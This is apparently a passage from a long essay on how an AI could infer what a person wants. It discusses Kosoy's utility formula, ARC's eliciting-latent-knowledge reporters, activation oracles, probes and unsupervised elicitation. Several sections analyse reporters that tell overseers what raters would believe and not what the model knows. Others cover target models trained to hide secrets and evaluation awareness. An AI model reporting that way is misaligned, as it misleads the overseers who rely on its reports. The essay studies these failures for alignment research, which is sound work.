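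The data also gave some support to less restricted models. Ho and Griffiths report that with all the data, an unconstrained network predicted choices better than every existing psychological theory. That network took both gambles as input together, so it didn't have to give each one its own value. If what a gamble is worth to people depends on the alternative, their choices may not come from any single *u*. However, Peterson and colleagues found that a mixture of classic theories predicted just as well and reached high accuracy with much less data. So a model can keep an interpretable part without losing much accuracy, at least for gambles about money, where the outcomes are amounts that anyone can list in advance.

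Agrawal and colleagues tried another way of combining the two approaches. They worked with the Moral Machine data, in which people made more than 10 million decisions about which pedestrians a self-driving car should hit when it can't avoid a collision. They used an opaque network to find features that a simpler model lacked, and added them until the simpler model predicted about as well. The features had names, so a regulator could discuss them. This is a kind of elicitation, though it shows what influences people's decisions without showing which influences they would endorse.

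Centaur, which Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, has no part designated for values. It is the version of Llama 3.1 mentioned earlier, trained further on transcripts of psychology experiments, and the same network predicted behaviour in gambling, memory and learning tasks. For participants outside its training data, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made. Models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments typically assigned about 57%, and Centaur outperformed them in nearly all cases.

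Some of this accuracy may come from shortcuts. When researchers at Zhejiang University replaced the instructions in some of the experiments with misleading ones, Centaur often kept predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions. A model that understood the task should have changed its predictions. Centaur might still have understood the task, because a transcript also contains the participant's earlier choices, from which a good observer could often guess what the person was trying to do. But a network can continue a pattern of choices without representing what the choices are for.

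Centaur is probably the closest existing model to the predictor in Marks's plan, at least for people in general. It is more accurate than models with a labelled utility function, but researchers have no particular place to look for one in it. They could train a reporter for it, but they would then need the normative assumptions in the reporter instead.

### Scoring utility functions by how well someone serves them

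Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, thinks that behaviour alone may be enough to assign someone a utility function. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she rejects Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that it is not. She acknowledges that any policy is optimal for a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy, but proposes looking for a simple utility function that the person serves much better than a random policy would.

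*PreDCA*, an exposition of the alignment scheme for which Kosoy developed the idea, gives a formula. Let *π* be Ines's policy, *U(π)* the utility it achieves according to some function *U*, and *ρ* a policy drawn at random from a distribution *ξ*. The probability that *U* is her utility function is then

$$\Pr[U] \;\propto\; \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\rho \sim \xi}\big[\,U(\rho) \geq U(\pi)\,\big]}$$

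The numerator is larger for functions with shorter descriptions. The denominator is the chance that a random policy does at least as well as Ines, so the fraction grows as her performance becomes harder to match by luck. In base-2 logarithms, the score of *U* is the improbability of matching her by luck, measured in bits, minus the number of bits needed to describe *U*.

To check this against the degenerate pairs, suppose Ines makes 100 choices between two options. A reasonable description of what she wants takes 20 bits, and a full description of her behaviour takes 60. In the middle column of scores, every possible policy is equally likely. In the last column, policies that are simple to describe and quick to compute are more likely. Suppose the chance of matching her by the reasonable standard is one in 2⁵⁰ for the middle column and one in 2⁴⁵ for the last.

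| Utility function | Bits to describe it | Score if all policies are equally likely | Score if simple policies are likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 20 | 50 − 20 = 30 | 45 − 20 = 25 |
| Negative of the reasonable one | 21 | 0 − 21 = −21 | 0 − 21 = −21 |
| Zero for everything | about 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 for doing exactly what she does, otherwise 0 | 60 | 100 − 60 = 40 | 60 − 60 = 0 |

The formula easily rules out the negated reward, because almost any policy would avoid Ines's brother better than she does. It also rules out the indifferent pair, since every policy earns zero, just as hers does. The greedy pair is harder. If all policies are equally likely, only one in 2¹⁰⁰ copies her exactly, and the greedy function gets the highest score. Readers of *PreDCA* noticed this problem. When an agent chooses among more than two actions at each step, every extra action written into the utility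 function adds more to its score than to the length of its description. Drawing the random policies from a distribution that favours simple ones solves the problem, because the 60 bits that describe Ines's behaviour then appear on both sides of the subtraction and cancel.

This works only if the measure of simplicity takes computing effort into account. "Do whatever is best according to *U*" is a very short description of an excellent policy. If the measure counted only length, that policy might take only 25 bits to describe, and the reasonable function could then score no more than 5. Kosoy's idea is that a goal explains behaviour when it is hard to achieve, so that a good policy is much more complex by this measure than a statement of the goal. She has also defined a version for unlimited computing power, but in the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she calls it only a toy model.

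So Kosoy's measure excludes the standard degenerate pairs without anyone labelling a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still holds, but Kosoy avoids it by assuming that people are better than chance at getting what they want. That is also a normative assumption, though few would dispute it, and it is much weaker than assuming near-optimal behaviour.

The measure helps less with consistent mistakes, such as Ines turning off her alarm every time. A utility function that ranks sleep above running takes a few more bits to describe than one that leaves out her mornings, but a policy that sleeps through every alarm is equally easy to describe. The extra bits roughly cancel, so the score barely distinguishes wanting to sleep from being unable to get up. If the reasonable utility function ranks running above sleep, her mornings count against it.

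A reader of *PreDCA* raised a similar objection about happiness. One utility function might define happiness as certain chemical states in the brain, and another as what people would call happiness if they were much wiser. Ordinary human behaviour scores about equally well under both. The chemical definition is probably simpler, so the formula would favour it, and an AI that adopted it might put everyone's brain in a vat.

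Kosoy does not claim that the measure always picks out a single utility function. She suspects that utility functions become somewhat ambiguous for imperfect agents, and that an AI could resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily or by acting cautiously. She once conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined utility functions, meaning that a policy ideal for one candidate function would be nearly ideal for any other. She later came to think that her formal statement of the conjecture was false but that some other version might be true. Even a correct version might not apply to people, who are far from perfect agents.

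Nobody has tried the formula on real human behaviour, and the description length it uses is uncomputable, so an AI would have to estimate it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers a related measure that researchers can already compute, based on the mathematics of inverse reinforcement learning. The measure can score a system against one known utility function, a whole class of them, or a chosen set of variables that the system's goals might involve. The paper's experiments are small.

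Kosoy's measure would in principle let a company do without the reporter, because the only information about Ines that the formula requires is her policy, which a perfect predictor supplies. But the company would still have to write down candidate utility functions in terms of things Ines never observes directly, such as Tomas's health. Kosoy lists this form of the pointers problem as one she has not yet solved.

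## Training a reporter to say what a person wants

Unlike Kosoy's formula, Marks's plan depends on training a reporter. Christiano and colleagues spend most of their report on ways this training could go wrong, using the example of a diamond in a vault. Most of these problems also arise when the reporter is trained to say what Ines wants, and some are worse.

### Two reporters with the same score

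The simplest method starts with a trained predictor. Christiano and colleagues picture it working in two stages, first inferring what is happening in the vault and then turning the result into predicted footage. Trainers attach the reporter after the first stage, so that it can use everything the predictor has inferred, and train it on questions that people can answer with confidence. They can get such questions by letting a weak AI run the vault. People can follow what a weak AI does, and any tampering with a camera would be clumsy enough for them to notice. The trainers hope that the reporter will keep answering truthfully when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow.

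There is some reason for this hope, because the predictor already has to model the situation, and the easiest way to answer questions may be to translate that model into human terms, as a direct translator does. But another kind of reporter, a *human simulator*, would do equally well in training. It ignores most of the predictor's model, computes what a person who saw the footage and the planned actions would believe, and gives that as its answer. While a weak AI runs the vault, people's beliefs about the diamond are true, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. Their answers differ only when a plan is good enough to fool people, and then the human simulator wrongly reports that the diamond is safe.

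The human simulator may even have an advantage, because the training labels are human judgements. If a labeller makes a mistake, the simulator reproduces it, and training penalises the direct translator for giving the correct answer.

### What a rater would say and what Ines would say

Christiano and colleagues ask only about plain facts, so applying their method to values goes beyond what they propose. Suppose the company attaches a reporter to its predictor of Ines and trains it on questions of the form "Does Ines want this?" It hires raters, who read her messages and label the questions that seem easy to them. At least three reporters could fit these labels:

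- an *aim translator* gives whatever the predictor's model of Ines treats as her aim;
- a *rater simulator* gives the answer a rater would give;
- a *self-report simulator* gives the answer Ines would give.

All three agree in ordinary cases, but not when she is addicted, deceives herself or has her facts wrong.

| Case | Question | Aim translator | Rater simulator | Self-report simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
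| Ordinary | Does Ines want to visit her brother on Friday? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Addicted | She has been trying to give up smoking. Does she want the cigarettes she is about to buy? | Yes | No | No |
| Self-deceived | She believes she longs to write a novel, but fills every free week with other things. Does she want a free week for writing? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misinformed | She thinks a herbal tea will cure her brother's migraines, but it won't. Does she want to buy the tea? | No | No | Yes |

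These answers depend on the details. The aim translator answers yes for the cigarettes because her craving best predicts that she will buy them. It answers no for the tea because the predictor treats her brother's relief as the aim. The raters know the tea is useless, but their only evidence about the novel is what she writes, and they believe her.

With the diamond, the direct translator is right whenever the predictor is, but the aim translator can be wrong even when the predictor is right. It may well be right about the novel, but most people would agree with Ines about the cigarettes, and whether she "wants" the tea depends partly on how one uses the word. A company with a perfect aim translator would therefore still need a normative assumption about cravings.

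The company is unlikely to get an aim translator anyway if its raters make systematic mistakes. Suppose they label 10,000 questions, and 1% of these are like the one about the novel, where Ines misleads both herself and the raters. A reporter that answers every question correctly disagrees with 100 labels. The rater simulator disagrees with none, so training favours it by 100 items. Random slips would not have this effect, because neither reporter can predict them. Collecting more labels of the same kind would widen the gap, to 10,000 items with a million labels.

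Christiano and colleagues say that if trainers needed only 10,000 examples to produce an honest reporter, they could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. The raters in this example make mistakes a hundred times as often. Their report suggests several ways to reduce the damage. Trainers could penalise an answer only if it is clearly worse than some alternative. They could have an AI critic point out how a labeller might be wrong, and drop the label if the labeller is no longer sure. They could also find the few labels with an unusually large influence on the reporter and recheck or discard them.

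A critic could help with the novel by pointing out what Ines did with her last ten free weeks. But if the critic is good, raters may become unsure about most of the difficult cases and drop them. The remaining labels would mostly cover ordinary cases, where all three reporters agree.

### Deciding when an answer is wrong

ARC's researchers test training methods on paper, in a kind of game. One player proposes a method, and the other describes a possible situation in which the method would produce a bad reporter. To win, the second player has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it "knows" better. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake and the reporter says the diamond is still there, all three conditions are easy to check.

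A predictor of people easily meets the condition about understanding, because it can predict how they would use the word "want" in almost any situation. But for an answer to be unambiguously wrong, it usually has to concern something concrete, and the situation has to be a central example, not a borderline one. The answers to the questions about the cigarettes, the novel and the tea are all open to dispute.

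It is also hard to show that the reporter's answer contradicts what the model knows. For Christiano and colleagues, the clearest sign is a model that correctly predicts the consequences of an event while denying that the event happened. Suppose the reporter says that Ines does not want the cigarettes, and the predictor correctly forecasts that she will buy them. These are consistent because people often do things they would rather not do. Armstrong and Mindermann use pairs of planners and rewards to show that any account of her wants can fit her behaviour if one assumes suitable mistakes.

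The test still catches gross errors. If a reporter said that Ines wanted her brother to fall under a train, anyone could reject that answer without a theory of value. But raters would reject it too, so a rater simulator would never give it. The test is of little use when the raters may be wrong, which is when the company most needs it.

### A predictor that already models the raters

A predictor of people already contains much of what a human simulator needs, although so far we have assumed that the simulator has to learn how people think from scratch. If the company's model can predict Ines's messages, it can probably also predict how someone would answer if asked whether she wants a free week for writing. A rater simulator only needs to pass the question to the part of the model that predicts such answers and repeat the result. An aim translator has to find the value component, if there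 is one, and put its contents into words.

Christiano and colleagues discuss this possibility in an appendix on weight sharing, which means the reporter reuses parts of the predictor instead of learning its own. They think weight sharing is almost inevitable if the reporter and predictor are trained together. Christiano had earlier treated it as the main example of the problem, but he and his colleagues no longer do. Even if trainers stopped the reporter from reusing the predictor's model of people, it could build its own, and that might still be simpler than translating honestly. A method that prevents the reporter from modelling people would presumably deal with reuse too. Christiano and colleagues also prefer a counterexample that applies to predictors of any subject, including subjects that don't involve people.

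This is a good reason for a theorist to focus on the general case, but the company has a more immediate problem. For a predictor of vault footage, simulating a labeller might take a lot of extra computation, so a suitable penalty on computation could discourage it. For a predictor of people, most of that extra computation is unnecessary.

### Labellers who know more

A reporter may end up copying its labellers, so it would help to have labellers who know more. Someone could operate the vault by hand, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera software. The operator thinks of three and exploits one. The observers think of three others, check them and find nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observers gets the answer wrong, but one that simulates a person who checks all hundred gets it right. That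 reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

AI assistants could teach the labellers more physics, but Christiano and colleagues argue that this may take far more resources than training a network to acquire the same knowledge. For example, training a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does may take far more resources than training one that only predicts the shape. They also consider *imitative generalisation*, a speculative method that searches for the changes to people's picture of the world that would let them predict best. But the best picture might not include diamonds or robbers, in which case people could not use it to label anything they care about.

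The company could ask Ines to label the data, since she often knows what she is trying to do when raters do not. The self-report simulator would then get a perfect score, even on the novel. The company could also ask her brother and her therapist, and show them ten years of her diaries. The reporter that best fitted their labels would simulate a well-informed committee, which could be a real improvement because it would judge many cases correctly. But the operator of the vault knows what happened because she did it, and nobody, not even Ines, has such direct knowledge of everything Ines wants.

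### Penalties on how the reporter works

Since better labels are not enough, Christiano and colleagues look for penalties that would make training favour the direct translator even when both reporters fit the data. One candidate is a penalty on complexity, because a human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms.

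The human model has a fixed size, but the definitions get longer as the predictor's terms become less like human ones. In the Game of Life example, a translator has to store the full pattern of cells for each object, so the translator's length grows in proportion to the pattern. The rules people use to predict how objects move and decay grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, simulating people is simpler than translating.

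Systematic errors in the labels also make this penalty less likely to work. With 10,000 labels and 1% of them wrong, an honest reporter does best by stating every answer with 99% confidence. Its log loss is then about 808 bits higher than that of a reporter that predicts every label. To outweigh this, a complexity penalty measured in bits would have to be more than 808 bits lower for the honest reporter. For Ines, the penalty might instead be lower for the rater simulator, since most of what that reporter needs is already in the predictor.

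A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness. To answer even one question, a human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from all the evidence, while a direct translator may be able to look the answer up. But the penalty favours the translator only if the training questions are hard enough for people that simulating their answers is slow, and if translation stays fast even in a huge predictor. Christiano and colleagues consider this one of the more hopeful ideas. It seems less hopeful for questions about what a person wants, because raters answer many of them with a quick guess, which takes little computation to simulate.

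The penalty could also discourage the reporter from using results that the predictor computes late. Suppose a robber puts a fake picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the picture tears a week later. A direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but a human simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether people will ever notice. This seems promising for Ines, because she normally wants something before anyone says anything about it.

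Unfortunately, a predictor can sometimes work out what people will believe before it works out the truth. If a robber tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal, the predictor can determine early on that nobody will notice a theft. A reporter trained to answer quickly could then say that the diamond is safe. Similarly, a predictor may work out what raters will say about Ines from her age, job and family, long before it works out what she in particular wants. The digital twins also gained little accuracy from anything beyond demographic facts.

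Another proposal penalises reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator works only with a predictor whose internal variables mean what the translator assumes they mean, much as a dictionary works for only one language. A human simulator that looks only at the footage would work with any predictor that produces footage. It could get around the penalty by checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it is not. This check is easy to add if the predictor is simple to describe. A predictor of human psychology is not simple to describe, but the penalty fails in that case for another reason. Christiano and colleagues expect both kinds of reporter to depend equally on the part of the predictor that models people, so any advantage for the direct translator has to come from the other parts, and a predictor of Ines may have hardly any.

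The most elaborate penalty is for inconsistency between answers to different questions. In the report's example, an AI guarding the vault sometimes does something that looks harmless, such as reading the same memory location over and over. The predictor has learned that this often corrupts the camera. It then assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the AI stopping the robber, so the diamond appears safe about half the time. People do not know about this effect, and they consider tampering and a successful defence equally unlikely.

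When a human simulator has to explain why the diamond appears safe, it splits the cases evenly between the two explanations. The table shows each reporter's percentages.

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond really safe | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Human simulator | 25 | 25 | 0.5 | 6 |

In the human simulator's answers, tampering and safety almost never occur together, because either one is enough to explain the footage. A person could notice this odd pattern without knowing anything about memory, and the trainers could penalise it. But a reporter could also learn to start from human beliefs and adjust its answers until such patterns disappear. This would require information about where people go wrong, which a model only somewhat better than the human one might supply with a small fraction of the computation needed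 to run the full predictor. Christiano and colleagues say that this argument is far from conclusive, and that some consistency check may yet give honest reporters a large advantage.

Consistency checks could expose a careless rater simulator. If Ines wants a flat by the station only to visit her brother, she should stop wanting it when he moves away, and a reporter that treats each question separately may miss this. However, the rational, anti-rational and indifferent accounts of Ines are all consistent, so these checks can't distinguish between them. Real people's wants are often inconsistent, so an honest reporter could do worse on the checks than one that makes her wants seem more consistent than they are.

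If they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A similar rule wouldn't work for wants, because a single reporter's "no" could just as easily reflect a rater's prejudice as a truth that the other reporters missed. But the company could still use disagreements between the reporters to decide which questions to discuss with Ines.

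### Labels too noisy to copy

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth proposes starting with a predictor that has a simple embedding of human values, then training a second system, with access to the predictor, on data about what people want. The data always come from some imperfect process, such as asking raters. If the data are noisy enough, the second system may never learn the details of that process, and could instead score well by using the predictor's representation of human values as a stand-in for it.

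Training a reporter to say what a person wants requires data that are good enough to point to human values but too poor to reveal how people collected them. Wentworth says that such data may not exist.

When labels are limited, random errors could hide a systematic one. Take the earlier example of 10,000 labels with a 1% systematic error, and suppose that someone also reverses 45% of them at random. On average, the rater simulator would agree with 5,500 labels and a fully correct reporter with 5,490. Chance would typically change this gap by about 10, so the labels hardly distinguish the two. Both still do far better than a reporter that guesses, which would agree with about 5,000, give or take 50. With a million such labels, the gap between the simulator and the correct reporter grows to 1,000 and the typical effect of chance only to about 100, so the labels clearly distinguish them.

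Inside the window, the labels no longer distinguish between the two reporters, so the result depends on which one is easier for the second system to learn. A commenter on the post objected that a very good predictor will represent both people's values and what people *say* about them, probably with a separate concept of the latter for each of several groups. If the labels come from what people say, one of these concepts is likely to fit the labels better than the values themselves do. Wentworth agreed, and said this was basically why his estimate of 10 to 20% was so low.

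The commenter also suggested temporarily removing the predictor's concepts of what people say, which might be easier to identify than its concepts of what they value, but did not expect this to work. It would be a particular problem in Ines's case, because much of the evidence about what she wants comes from her messages. Removing everything the predictor had learned about how she talks about her wants might also remove some of what it had learned about the wants themselves.

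### A lie detector for values

Armstrong's proposal relies on a fact about people rather than networks. Most of us have seen someone hesitate or force a smile while claiming a value they obviously don't hold. Armstrong finds it puzzling that lying about values produces the usual signs of lying, because behaviour does not determine anyone's values, so nobody could ever check such a claim.

*Using lying to detect human values* argues that people have a model of their own values, so those values feel like facts to them, and lying about them triggers the same reactions as lying about where they were last night. It suggests training an AI to detect lies about factual matters, where researchers can check the truth, and then applying it to a large collection of statements about values. This requires one normative assumption, that lying about values resembles lying about facts.

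Training the reporter on people's own statements, screened for lies, has an advantage over asking raters, because the training labels can be correct. If Ines falsely tells her manager that she would love to work weekends, a good lie detector could flag the statement, and the company could leave it out of the reporter's training data.

A commenter objected that most people who claim values they don't have are not lying. They sincerely believe that they are kind or that they love animals, and don't notice that their behaviour doesn't match. Ines would pass the test both when she talks about her novel and when she says she wants the tea. So the lie detector would improve a self-report simulator by removing deliberate lies, but the result would still only simulate self-reports. Another commenter pointed out that we learn very little from "I value animals", and would learn more from how someone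 weighs animals against economic growth. An AI that has to make trade-offs needs such comparisons, but people may have no settled view on many of them to report truthfully.

### ARC's work since 2021

The 2021 report expressed the hope of making significant progress by the end of 2022, or at least learning why the problem was hard. Christiano gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change the researchers' picture of the problem. They had found no penalty that worked in every case, but they thought several had exposed weaknesses in the counterexamples.

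A later overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, describes most of the approaches in that report as "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing". ARC had turned to explaining how networks produce their outputs. If researchers could explain why the predicted footage normally shows a diamond, they could look for cases where it shows one for a different reason. ARC calls this *mechanistic anomaly detection* and hopes to apply it to ELK.

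ARC's work became more mathematical after that. The 2026 account *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* credits much of ARC's recent progress to the Matching Sampling Principle. In this work, researchers try to estimate what a network does on average by analysing its workings, and to do so as well as they could by running it on many sample inputs. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its estimates for small networks with random weights.

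Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. ARC plans to find explanations for how powerful networks behave in training, use them to predict how the networks will behave elsewhere, and build those predictions into a better training objective. He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is practical. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of knowing within 6 to 12 months.

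He still believes that explanations would let trainers define an objective in terms of the causes of what they observe, which is roughly what ELK was for. But ARC has not spent much time on this recently, because it must first find a way to produce explanations. Even a complete success would help more with the diamond than with Ines. The company could learn that her messages had an unusual cause, such as someone else using her phone, but to learn what she wants, it would still have to decide which ordinary causes of her behaviour count as wants.

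### Networks that read other networks' activations

Other researchers have built reporters using a method that closely resembles the simple one ARC started from. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, which they call oracles, to answer questions about the *activations* of another model, the target. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. The oracle is a copy of the target with a small set of additional trained weights. Its prompt contains some placeholder symbols and a question, and the researchers add the target's activations to the oracle's own at the placeholders' positions.

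The researchers trained each oracle on about a million examples whose answers they knew. Some were questions about instructions the target had received, such as what tone to take. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, or tasks where the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the ones whose activations it was given. The researchers then tested the oracles on targets that had been trained separately to hide something. Some targets had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. Another target followed hidden instructions without revealing them. The oracle scored 59% on that test, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of this kind.

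These results give some support to ARC's original hope that a reporter trained on easy questions will generalise to harder ones. The oracles' training included no activations from a model trained to keep secrets, but they could still sometimes read them. However, they are often wrong, and they give an answer even when they have little evidence, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty.

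The test closest to Ines's case involved 100 fictional people, each with a country of origin and a favourite sport, drink, food, kind of music and board game. Karvonen and colleagues trained targets on 500 invented biographies and interviews for each person, gave each target only a person's name, and asked the oracle about that person's origin and favourites. The oracles for openly available models were right about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without the special training. The oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. When asked directly, the openly available targets could answer more than 80% of these questions, so their oracles missed most of what the targets had learned.

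A favourite food is a simple preference, and the biographies stated it outright, so the targets did not have to infer it from what someone ordered. Nobody in the biographies was addicted or self-deceived. The test shows that an oracle can sometimes retrieve a stored fact about what a person likes, but not whether it could report a want that a predictor had inferred from behaviour.

An oracle can also give the right answer without using the target's activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared a reader trained with an earlier method to an ordinary copy of the same model that saw the original text but no activations. Both answered questions such as which currency a country uses. For one model, both were right 64% of the time. For another, the reader was right 61% of the time and the copy without activations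 68%. When the reader had learned facts that the target had not, it often answered from those facts as if the target had learned them too.

This resembles the human simulator, except that the reporter gives its own beliefs, rather than a rater's, in place of the target's. Li and colleagues first used the fictional people to test for this problem, and in their version the earlier readers did no better than chance, within the margin of error. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles did better in a recreated version of the test. The oracles had not seen the biographies, so they could not have answered from their own knowledge.

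This would be hard to rule out with a real predictor of people. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026), the oracle and the target share all their weights except for two small sets of additions. An oracle built on a predictor of people would therefore contain as much information about people in general as the predictor does. It could give a plausible account of Ines from her age and job, and the company would have no list of correct answers to check it against.

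Researchers continue to use the method. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, published in November 2026, asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in a test or in real use. It asked the question with the two options in both orders, because the order can affect the answer.

Training an oracle specially for its task can make it worse at that task. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained further on activations from models with a secret word could develop blind spots for the concepts they were supposed to reveal. A company that wanted a reporter for Ines would probably begin in the same way, by training an oracle further on activations from the model that predicts her.

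## Experiments that read value judgements out of trained networks

An activation oracle contains so much information about people that it can sometimes answer correctly without reading the target. A *probe*, which is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to test whether they encode a particular fact, avoids most of this problem. It is too simple to contain much information about people, so it has to get most of what it needs from the network. Several teams have used probes and related methods to read judgements about what is good, pleasant or wanted from networks that were not trained to report them.

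### Apples and an electric fence

Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, tested something close to the first step of Marks's plan two years before Marks described it. Wichers trained an agent by reinforcement learning to press a button that collects apples. If the agent takes too many, a simulated human becomes angry and starts taking apples back, which reduces the agent's reward. A second button turns on an electric fence that scares the human away, but the fence lowers the reward at every step. The best strategy is to turn it on only when the human is about to become angry, so a good agent has to keep track of the human's mood. The agent's only input was a picture of the scene, with colours and positions that varied at random.

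Wichers then trained small classifiers on 50 examples to predict whether the human was content, meaning neither angry nor scared away. The score is the *AUC*, the chance that a classifier ranks a random case of contentment above a random case of discontent. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| What the classifier read | AUC |
|---|---|
| The agent's activations | 0.93 |
| The single most informative activation | 0.88 |
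| The picture itself | 0.80 |
| The agent's estimates of how good each action is | 0.79 |
| Activations of an agent that lost nothing when the human took apples | 0.79 |
| A compressed version of the picture | 0.60 |

The agent that lost nothing had no incentive to track the human's mood, and its activations were about as useful as the picture. This suggests the main agent's activations were more informative because it had needed to anticipate the human, not just because it had learned to process pictures. Fifty examples were enough, which is also encouraging because a company would have few reliable labels for what Ines wants.

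However, the simulated human takes apples when angry and leaves them alone when content. A probe meant to detect whether the human is content might therefore detect whether the human will take apples, and the experiment includes no case that could distinguish the two. The human also never acts against its own wishes or misreports them.

### One direction for pleasantness

In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023) looked for something similar in language models' *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. They tested the embeddings on the utilitarianism section of ETHICS, a large collection of moral scenarios with human labels. The task in that section is to pick the more pleasant of two situations, for example buying a toothbrush with soft bristles or one that hurts your gums. The labels record human judgements from the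 perspective of a typical person in the US.

For each pair, they prompted the model twice, swapping the order of the situations, and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, without using labels. They used labels only to decide which end of the direction meant "more pleasant". With one OpenAI embedding model, this single direction identified the more pleasant situation 73.7% of the time. BERT-large, an older language model that other researchers had trained on all the labelled examples, reached 74.6%.

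The 73.7% is the best result from many combinations of model and prompt. Freire and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt strongly affected the results and that the best wording differed between models, so someone without labels would not have known which combination to trust. When they embedded each situation separately, the best result was 68.4%.

"Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings" concludes that language models develop implicit representations of human utility just by learning to predict text. The direction it finds in a model's embeddings might represent how pleasant a situation is for the person in it, what Americans would call pleasant, or only whether the words sound cheerful. All three would rank a scenario with soft bristles above one with sore gums, so comparisons like that can't show which one the direction represents.

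### Searching for answers that fit together

Freire and colleagues needed very few human labels, and other researchers have tried to use none. This approach, called *unsupervised elicitation*, extracts a model's own judgements, usually by searching for mutually consistent answers.

Burns and colleagues introduced an influential early method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in 2022. CCS makes two versions of each claim, one labelled true at the end and the other labelled false, and trains a probe to give them opposite and confident scores. A probe that detects truth would do this, since exactly one label is right, but so would a probe for anything else that reverses between the versions, such as whether a character in the prompt would agree. The method also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true".

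Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to narrow the choice with a method called *internal coherence maximisation* (ICM). It starts from a language model trained only to predict text, and looks for the set of true-or-false labels that the model finds most coherent as a whole. For a dataset *D* of claims *xᵢ* with labels *yᵢ*, the first part of the score is *mutual predictability*:

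$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled claims}\big)$$

This is high when the model could guess each label from the others. By itself it can reward calling every claim true, because each label is then easy to guess. ICM therefore also counts logical contradictions *I(D)*, such as calling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" true, and maximises

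$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

where *α* sets the balance between the two parts. Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and removes any contradictions.
2. It picks another claim and gives it the label that the model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
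3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the one with the best score.
4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by an amount *d*, it accepts the change with probability *e*^(−*d*/*T*), where *T* shrinks over time, so that the search can escape early mistakes but settles down later.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels, which means training it further on them.

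One of their examples has four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on a programmer's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. A logically consistent labelling marks exactly one claim in each pair as true. A labelling in which honesty and correct code are the harmless options meets this requirement, but so does one in which lying and cheating are. Consistency is not enough to decide between them, just as Ines's behaviour is not enough to distinguish her reward function from its negative. The model's training text breaks the tie, because it leads the model to predict that people will call honesty harmless.

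Coherence here therefore depends on what the model predicts people will write. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) analyses it as the joint likelihood of the model's answers under the pretrained model, which is equivalent to preferring the answers with the shortest description in that model's terms. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for short descriptions fails in any reasonable programming language. A language model is very different from a programming language, because it was trained on text people wrote and already favours their usual interpretations. That may be why ICM works without labels, but it also makes the method depend on what people say.

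### Better than human labels?

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Alpaca, a dataset in which the model picks the more helpful and harmless of two responses to a user. They fine-tuned the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on labels from different sources and trained a CCS probe.

| Method | Accuracy on Alpaca (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ICM labels | 68.0 |
| Fine-tuning on one human label per example | 65.5 |
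| Fine-tuning on labels from the model GPT-4o | 65.2 |
| CCS probe | 53.0 |

ICM reached 90.9% on questions about common misconceptions, compared with 92.0% for fine-tuning on correct labels. It reached 77.0% on checking solutions to math problems, compared with 78.1% for fine-tuning.

The correct answers for Alpaca were majority votes among four human raters, so ICM predicted the majority slightly better than a model trained on individual raters' labels. This is useful for training a chatbot cheaply, but a good model of raters would also get this result, since a majority vote removes much of the random error in individual labels.

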